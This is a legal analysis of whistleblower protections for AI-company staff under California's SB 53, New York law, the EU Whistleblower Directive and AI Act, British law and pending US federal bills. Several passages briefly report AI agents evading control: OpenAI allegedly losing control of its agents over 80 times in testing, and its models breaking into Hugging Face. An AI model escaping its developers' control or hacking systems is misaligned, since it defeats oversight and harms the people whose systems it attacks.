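SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules.

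Only a "covered employee" can use the section, meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes broad and narrow readings of this definition. On a broad reading, anyone with security duties might qualify, because critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that leads to a loss of property. On a narrow reading, only the team that handles catastrophic risks would qualify. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers would probably qualify on either reading, but a product engineer who came across the same danger by chance might not qualify on either.

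A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, writes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and which attorney general the law means (Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). The second question matters less because the US attorney general is a federal authority.

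Covered employees can also call the state attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. This rule is at least one exception to the lack of confidentiality rules for outside reports, which LawAI criticises.

Section 1107.1 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports. The older section 1102.5 mentions rules and policies but not contracts, and SB 53 adds a ban on new contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports under that section. An agreement that bars staff from talking to the press can still be valid.

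Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either post a permanent workplace notice and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it.

Large frontier developers, those above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

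LawAI points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who is honestly but unreasonably alarmed could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them. The law doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify who wrote a report, and on a small safety team the technical details may be enough to reveal the writer.

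An employee who sues is subject to the same contributing-factor test as under section 1102.5. They can also seek an injunction before trial by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An injunction stays in effect during an appeal. For someone whose visa or unvested equity depends on keeping the job, a quick order could help more than damages years later.

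### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
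- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion. The law also excludes information available in similar form elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity by the federal government. An employee who warned that the army's lawful use of a model could kill many people would probably have to rely on the law for defence contractors instead.

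These limits exclude serious dangers. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs may not qualify, however large it is. Gantt's example of a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes also doesn't qualify, because the harm builds up across many users and isn't on the list.

### Violations that any employee can report

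Employees outside the safety team can instead rely on section 1102.5, which protects all employees. SB 53 is a state statute, so a breach of it is a violation of law under that section. Section 1107.1 confirms this by preserving the right of employees who are "not covered employees" to report violations of SB 53.

Whistleblowers could report false statements, missing risk summaries and broken framework commitments. They could also report a developer's failure to tell the authorities about a critical safety incident in time. The limit is normally 15 days, but it falls to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt.

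This route is more promising in Bullock and Arnold's example, in which a company misdescribes hacking tests and releases the model. The tens of millions of dollars in damage they imagine would not reach the $1 billion threshold, but an employee could report the false account of the tests if it misled readers about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's framework. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is not a violation, but an employee who reasonably believed it was one would still be protected.

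How much staff can report depends on what companies promise, because a framework with precise commitments can be violated in many more ways than a vague one. Companies write their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague.

### What lawmakers cut

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An analysis of the 2 September 2025 version still listed contractors. Three days later, amendments removed them and limited the new protection to employees with safety responsibilities. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

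A previous draft of the bill set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

It is hard to establish who asked for the September cuts. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The companies' general objections are on record in a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, who complained that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. They wanted protection to depend on illegality because researchers can reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. That is a fair concern, but they also wrongly suggested that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects reports of public danger.

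Some contractors who test models for AI companies may qualify as employees. LawAI suggests that a court could treat a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee, and California law generally presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Someone employed by an outside evaluator has a much weaker argument, since their employer is the evaluator rather than the AI company.

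### How much protection is left

Critics of the final law say it mostly gives the appearance of protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict enough damage. Luskin thinks the definitions make the law "all but unusable".

Under SB 53, section 1107.1 covers activities that "pose" a danger, which includes harm that has not happened yet. The Public Press overstates the law's limits when it reports that SB 53 protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, probably because the definition of a critical safety incident usually does require actual harm. That definition determines which employees the section covers, not which dangers they may report. Employees also don't have to prove that more than 50 people would be hurt. They need only reasonable cause to believe it.

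LawAI calls the law a partial success. It credits SB 53 with greatly increasing the number of safety problems that employees can report, but shares the critics' concerns about contractors and the high threshold. It also doubts that reporting a lawful danger would achieve much, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. This assessment fits the text better than the harsher one. The protection is fairly broad for people who can point to a violation, but few of those who can point only to a danger qualify for it, and it is hard to know in advance who does.

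### Penalties for retaliation

Two figures appear in discussions of SB 53, $1 million and $10,000, and they apply to different conduct.

| What the company did | Maximum civil penalty | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke SB 53's rules on documents, incidents, false statements or following its framework | $1 million per violation | The state |
| Punished an employee for reporting a violation of law | $10,000 per employee for each violation | The employee |
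| Punished a covered employee for reporting a lawful danger | None specified in SB 53 | – |

The $1 million penalty covers a fixed list of failures by large developers, which does not include retaliation. Retaliation could lead to that penalty only indirectly, for instance if a company broke a promise in its framework not to punish staff who raised concerns. The $10,000 penalty comes from section 1102.5 and applies to violations of "this section". LawAI treats it as the penalty for retaliation under SB 53 in general, but the wording does not clearly cover retaliation for reports that only section 1107.1 protects. The 90-day presumption may not cover those reports either.

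The $10,000 penalty is less than a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Damages could cost a company far more, and Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) confirms that employers owe them under section 1102.5 in addition to the penalty. It is less clear whether section 1107.1 allows damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) reads that section as limiting whistleblowers to injunctions and legal fees. Luskin notes that the section doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it lets employers insist on arbitration.

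SB 53 leaves other remedies available. An employee dismissed for reporting a danger that broke no law could bring an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy and cite SB 53 as evidence of that policy. The argument seems strong, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

### SB 53's first year

No retaliation suit under section 1107.1 has become public, and there appears to be no official guidance on who is a covered employee. The attorney general's first annual report on whistleblower disclosures is not due until 2027, so the public does not know whether anyone has made a disclosure.

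The best-known Californian case by an AI safety whistleblower relies on law older than SB 53. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. He had also worried that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He left in September 2025, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), and SB 53 took effect more than three months later. His retaliation claims will probably depend on whether he reported what he reasonably thought was a violation of law.

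Outsiders have also accused OpenAI of breaking the transparency rules. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An employee who knew what assessments existed could take that information to the attorney general under section 1102.5.

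Wiener has called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California has since sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Employees may have those details. Section 1102.5 protects them if they give the information to investigators with reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation, though the trade secret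 exception leaves some risk.

California has no public list of large frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as one from public information, and considered xAI a frontier developer but not a large one. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so xAI almost certainly qualifies. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue threshold, and their newest models have probably passed the computing threshold, though companies rarely publish the figure. Anthropic expected SB 53 to cover it, writing in its letter of support that the bill would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

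### New York Labor Law 740

Since January 2022, New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, has protected workers who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of victims. An employee who warned a supervisor that a chatbot was contributing to psychotic episodes would have a good claim to protection in New York, but in California would have to identify a law that the company had broken.

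Section 740 also protects more people, including former employees, whom a company might otherwise threaten with a bad reference, and individual contractors who carry out the company's work. A freelancer who attacks models to find their faults could therefore qualify. The law applies whether or not reporting is part of the person's job.

In New York, the worker must report to a supervisor or a public body, which expressly includes members of Congress, agencies, courts and the police. Before going to a public body, the worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. California does not require workers to try to tell the employer first, so someone who moves between offices in the two states could easily get this wrong.

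A worker who wins under section 740 can get their job back, lost pay and legal fees, plus a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. But section 740 has no contributing-factor test and, unlike SB 53, does not ban restrictive contracts. The employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds. The law also mainly helps people who work in New York. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices there, but a researcher in San Francisco cannot choose New York law just because it is more generous.

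### The RAISE Act

New York's AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), adds no separate protection against retaliation. The Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law instead. An earlier version of the act would have protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly committee. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought much of it closer to SB 53.

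The act should still give workers more to report. Unless federal law displaces it, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. Workers will be able to report breaches of these duties under section 740 as violations of law. This includes individual contractors, whom California removed from SB 53.

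## European and British law

American law rarely protects an AI employee who goes to the press, but European Union and British law do under certain conditions. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have staff there and in Dublin.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to adopt into national law by December 2021. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope.

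The directive protects far more people than California's law does. Besides employees, it covers job applicants, former staff, contractors, shareholders, board members and trainees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. It also protects evaluators more clearly than any American law does, because people can report a breach at another organisation that they deal with through their work. For example, an evaluator employed in Berlin could report an AI developer whose model she had tested. If the developer then cancelled its contract with her employer, that could count as retaliation too, because the directive also protects organisations that reporters work for.

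Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within a further three months what they are doing about it. Public authorities must run their own channels with the same deadlines, except that they can take six months to respond in justified cases. Employees can go straight to an authority, whereas New York usually requires them to try their employer first.

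Under the EU whistleblower directive, an employee who claims retaliation has less to prove than under the contributing-factor test. She has to show that she made a protected report and that the company harmed her, for instance by dismissing her or giving her a bad reference. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for what it did. California's similar presumption applies only if the company acts within 90 days of the report, but the directive sets no such limit.

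In practice, employees depend on national law. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch note that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025. They add that a European Commission report had found faults in several of these laws, including in the protection against retaliation. Some countries go further than the directive requires. Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, and French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest. An employee in Dublin or Paris may therefore be able to report a danger even if no rule has been broken.

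### When an employee can go public

The directive protects someone who makes a breach public if at least one of these conditions applies:

1. The person reported it to an authority, with or without reporting it internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in some cases).
2. The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
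3. The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

The first condition is of little use when a company is about to release a model. Suppose a tester in Paris tells an authority on 1 September that her company skipped a required risk assessment. If the authority does nothing, she can go to a newspaper in early December, or in March if the authority had good reason to take six months. By then, the company may have already released the model in mid-September. To speak sooner, she would have to rely on the second condition. She might argue that the damage would be irreversible because nobody can recall published model weights.

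The third condition concerns the particular circumstances of the case, so a regulator's general shortage of staff is probably not enough to meet it, even if the shortage leads an employee to expect that the regulator will achieve nothing.

The directive covers reports inside the company, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public. A private message to an outside evaluator such as METR is none of these, so a researcher in Paris who sent one would be about as exposed as Tomek Korbak was at OpenAI. A company could solve this problem by hiring an evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. Reports to that evaluator would then count as internal.

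### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

People who report or go public under the directive are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The same immunity covers defamation, copyright, data protection and trade secret claims. It is much broader than the American trade secret immunity, which leaves employees open to a contract claim. Employees cannot waive these rights, and an arbitration clause agreed before the dispute cannot limit them.

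The directive also covers copying, which the American immunity does not clearly do. Whistleblowers are not liable for how they obtained information unless they committed a separate crime to get it. An employee who photographs a test report that she has permission to read should be safe, but one who hacks into a colleague's account could face prosecution. The disclosure must also be necessary to reveal the breach. Sending a regulator the results of a failed test probably meets that condition, but sending the model's training code as well probably doesn't, unless the code is evidence of the breach.

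A disclosure that meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions is also lawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, even if it is made to a newspaper. The Trade Secrets Directive also has its own exception, which requires a court to reject a company's claim against someone who revealed a secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct need not be illegal, so this exception might help someone who exposes a reckless but lawful release. But it is a defence only to a trade secret claim and does not stop the company from dismissing the person.

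### What the AI Act added

Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of the most capable models is inadequately protected against hackers. An employee could also report that the developer of such a model had failed to assess serious risks or hidden a serious incident from the authorities.

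The law was less clear before August. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the Commission did not think the directive automatically covered breaches of the AI Act. It could still cover AI problems that also broke rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the directive already covered breaches of it. The disagreement still matters to anyone whose employer punished them for a report made before August.

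The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so employees have fewer breaches to report for now. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the article on whistleblowers.

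More importantly, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether employees can report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Employees need only reasonable grounds to believe that their report is within the directive's scope, so they should not lose protection over an honest mistake about an unsettled point of law. They may have more trouble if their country has been slow to add the AI Act to its whistleblower law, a delay Koivula and Koch also warned about.

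### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, calls it the first in the world for AI professionals. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a developer can submit documents anonymously, in any EU language. They can then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox, still without giving their name.

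According to AIWI, three staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Pingen reports that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The details of an anonymous report may reveal who wrote it, as with SB 53's internal channel. The European Union's directive protects anonymous reporters if the company later identifies them. It also treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities.

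The AI Office can act on a report by demanding documents, testing a model itself and requiring a company to restrict or withdraw it, which the SEC cannot do. An insider can help by telling officials which documents to ask for. But the office may struggle to examine many reports closely. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the use of the reporting channel, and no known case has resulted from it.

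### An employee in California

The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but EU protection against retaliation depends on whether EU law governs the whistleblower's working relationship. If an engineer in San Francisco learns that her company, which sells its model in Europe, hid a serious incident from the AI Office, she may well have a breach to report. She can use the AI Office's channel, but AIWI says that she would have no EU protection against retaliation. A colleague employed in Dublin could send the same report and be protected. Koivula and Koch write that someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract is also covered, and that citizenship makes no difference.

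American law gives the engineer little help if she reports to the AI Office. SB 53's list of recipients, which LawAI sets out, includes no foreign regulator, and the federal trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers violations of federal, state and local rules, so a breach of the AI Act alone does not count. If the company identified her, it could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for SEC protection if the company had also misled its shareholders, but after *Digital Realty* she would have to report to the SEC as well.

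The channel still offers her anonymity and access to officials who understand AI and can act against the model. But if the same facts suggest a violation of SB 53, reporting them to California's attorney general would give her much better legal protection.

### British law

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and did not adopt it. Its workers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. They must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger need not involve illegal conduct or affect a minimum number of people. A DeepMind employee who told a manager that a chatbot was harming users' mental health would have a good claim to protection.

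Warnings about unlikely catastrophes are harder to bring under the act, because the danger must already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a breach of legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A worker who sees a 2% chance that a model will help someone carry out a mass attack might fail that test. She could argue that a 2% risk already endangers people, even if the attack will probably never happen.

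The conditions for protection depend on whom the worker tells. A report to the employer has no further conditions. Workers can also report to a body on an official list if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true and within that body's remit. The list includes the data protection and workplace safety regulators and members of Parliament, but apparently no body specifically responsible for AI safety.

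To tell anyone else, including a journalist, workers must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also meet one of these conditions:

- they have already told their employer or a listed body
- they reasonably expect retaliation if they do
- no listed body covers the matter, and they reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence

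These three conditions do not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious.

British law can therefore protect a disclosure to an outside evaluator, which the EU directive does not. A tribunal would consider who received the disclosure when deciding whether the worker acted reasonably, so a careful message to METR would be easier to defend than a post on X. A London employee who reported to the AI Office would have to meet the same conditions, because the office is not on the British list of prescribed persons. But British law recognises breaches of foreign law, so a report of a breach of the AI Act could qualify for protection.

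The act also voids a contract clause to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. The clause that bars some DeepMind staff from criticising Google therefore cannot stop them from reporting a danger to a suitable regulator. It could still apply to general criticism that reveals no danger or wrongdoing.

English courts have sometimes allowed newspapers to publish confidential information about a faulty product. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine used by the police. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions, and held that publication could be justified even if the company had done nothing wrong. A newspaper with an AI company's unpublished safety tests could make a similar argument.

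Dismissed workers face a harder test in Britain than under the EU directive, because the tribunal must find that the disclosure was the only or main reason for the dismissal. But they can claim no matter how long they worked for the company, and compensation has no upper limit. If they apply within seven days of the dismissal and seem likely to win, the tribunal can order the employer to keep paying them until the case ends.

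Recent British reforms have mostly concerned harassment. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, the whistleblower rules have expressly covered reports of sexual harassment since April 2026. The act also contains a ban on agreements that silence workers about harassment and discrimination. Like California's Silenced No More Act, it does little for someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model.

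## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

New York and Britain already protect workers who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. Several members of Congress have proposed extending that protection to AI workers nationwide. As of early December 2026, none of their proposals is known to have become law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The lead sponsor in the House is Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

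The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects people who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system.

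LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill, because California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of violations. The security provision is also unusual, because it would protect an employee who reported that an outsider could copy a model's weights, even without evidence that the lapse was illegal or that a stolen model would hurt anyone.

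The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and applies to nearly any business that pays them for work. Unlike SB 53, it has no revenue or computing threshold and doesn't depend on a person's duties. It could protect a product engineer in Seattle who learned by chance that a chatbot was worsening users' psychosis and that her managers were ignoring the problem, or a nurse whose hospital relied on a dangerous diagnostic system.

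Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whistleblowers could report to a supervisor, a colleague who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem, the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers need only act in good faith, but the bill's text requires them to reasonably believe that what they report is a violation or a vulnerability.

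No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't require arbitration first. But the bill doesn't widen the federal trade secret immunity, which covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so a company could still bring a trade secret claim against an employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The employee could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but would have to persuade a court.

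### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure of the aviation whistleblower law, including the contributing-factor test. If the department has not reached a final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The AWPA allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learns the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the worker must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, and the aviation law allows only 90 days, so a worker who waited four months might lose both the complaint and the right to sue. Sarbanes-Oxley originally had the same 90-day limit, which Congress lengthened to 180 days in 2010.

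A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and legal costs. Gitau and colleagues want to add court orders that keep people in their jobs while a case continues. The aviation procedure partly fills this gap by letting the Labor Department order reinstatement before its final decision. However, the department must investigate first, which often takes much longer than the 60 days the law allows.

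### The defence bill

A year after the AWPA was introduced, Bill Sponsor's page tracking the Senate bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed no action after the day of introduction. On 24 June 2026, its sponsors Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried a faster route by filing nearly the same text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

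The Congressional Record (2026) notes that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not rejected it and could still take it up later. But senators filed more than 200 amendments the same day, and most such amendments never get a vote.

The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one. By early December there was no public sign that the final defence bill would include the whistleblower amendment. Negotiators often settle the text in December, so this could still change.

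### The Great American AI Act

Rep. Obernolte's office has also published a much broader proposal, *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, dated 2 June 2026. It would create federal duties much like those in SB 53, requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents.

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a whistleblower section with the same main remedies as the AWPA. But the summary describes protection for people who report a violation of federal AI law and does not mention reports of danger.

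The draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would not affect general laws, so section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York should survive, but at least part of SB 53 probably would not. SB 53 now protects a risk tester in San Francisco who warns the attorney general of a catastrophic danger, even if her company has broken no law. Under the federal draft, she might lose that protection and get nothing in its place. She could argue that SB 53's whistleblower section remains in force because it regulates employment, not model development.

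Both the displacement of state law and the new federal duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they lapsed, state AI laws would apply again, and staff would have fewer federal violations to report.

| Proposal | Report of a danger that breaks no law | State AI laws | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWPA | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Unaffected | Introduced in May 2025 |
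| Defence bill amendment | Nearly identical to the AWPA | No known effect | Filed in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Not mentioned in the summary | Laws on model development suspended for three years | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

### The incoming Congress

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, so Grassley will lose his committee chair, but his Democratic co-sponsors will be in the majority. The change of control may not hurt the AWPA, since it has backers in both parties. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

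Other AI bills could make the AWPA more useful even without mentioning whistleblowers, because any breach of a new federal duty would be an AI violation that staff could report. In September, Coons and three other senators proposed disclosure rules for AI companies that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, sought to add containment language to that bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

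### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The whistleblower law for federal employees protects a report of a substantial and specific danger. The AWPA instead protects a report that a company failed to respond appropriately to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the wording about the company's response. They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains it, that courts would need years to work out what it means, and that any cosmetic response would give the company a defence. They also say that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, which overstates the burden somewhat because the bill requires only a reasonable belief.

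A bigger problem is that the bill, read literally, might not protect a tester when she first tells her manager about a danger, because the company has not yet had a chance to fail to respond. Safety staff make this kind of report most often. A court might read the bill more generously, but a tester who relied on that would be taking a risk.

The extra words are meant to prevent employees from claiming protection for reporting a danger that the company already has under control. Such claims could arise because every powerful model poses some danger, which companies employ safety teams to manage. Deleting the words would probably let in few bad claims, because someone who knows that the safeguards work can hardly have a reasonable belief that the danger is still substantial. The deletion would also protect employees who are the first to warn of a danger.

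### State law

The only legal violations the AWPA covers are federal ones, although most American law specific to AI comes from the states. An employee who reported that a company had broken its own safety framework, in violation of SB 53, would have no claim under the AWPA unless the breach also involved a federal violation, a danger or a security lapse. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws and to name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. They point out that the law for federal employees protects reports of a violation of "any law".

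They concede that this would complicate matters, because the Labor Department and federal courts would have to interpret the AI laws of many states, and companies that want a single national standard would object. The change would help staff less in California, where section 1102.5 already protects reports of violations of state law, than in states with weaker laws. It would still give Californians double back pay and a way to avoid arbitration.

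### Outside evaluators

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. A METR researcher who tests an OpenAI model works for METR, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so the bill wouldn't protect her against OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also let these people sue directly, since a Labor Department complaint may not suit someone the company never employed.

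Their wording may be too broad. Companies often let business customers try unreleased models under a written agreement, and those customers would qualify too. Developers might also give evaluators less access if ending it could lead to a lawsuit. A narrower version could cover only people who test or audit a model's safety.

Protecting evaluators' staff would not protect people who talk to them. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed over his communications with METR, would still have made his disclosure to someone outside the bill's list of recipients. The Great American AI Act comes closer to helping an employee in that position. It would require large developers to give licensed auditors timely access to unredacted records and to staff. Any confidentiality rules that companies imposed on the auditors would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the auditors would have to describe any important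 limits on what they could see. An employee who answered an auditor's questions would be helping the company meet a legal duty, but the summary doesn't list auditors among the people staff can safely report to.

### Equity

The AWPA doubles back pay but does not say whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues think whistleblowers could probably recover vested equity under the current bill, so explicitly including equity would mainly help them recover unvested equity. If equity counted, two years of doubled back pay for the median Anthropic engineer would come to about $2.2 million, compared with $960,000 to $1.25 million for cash alone.

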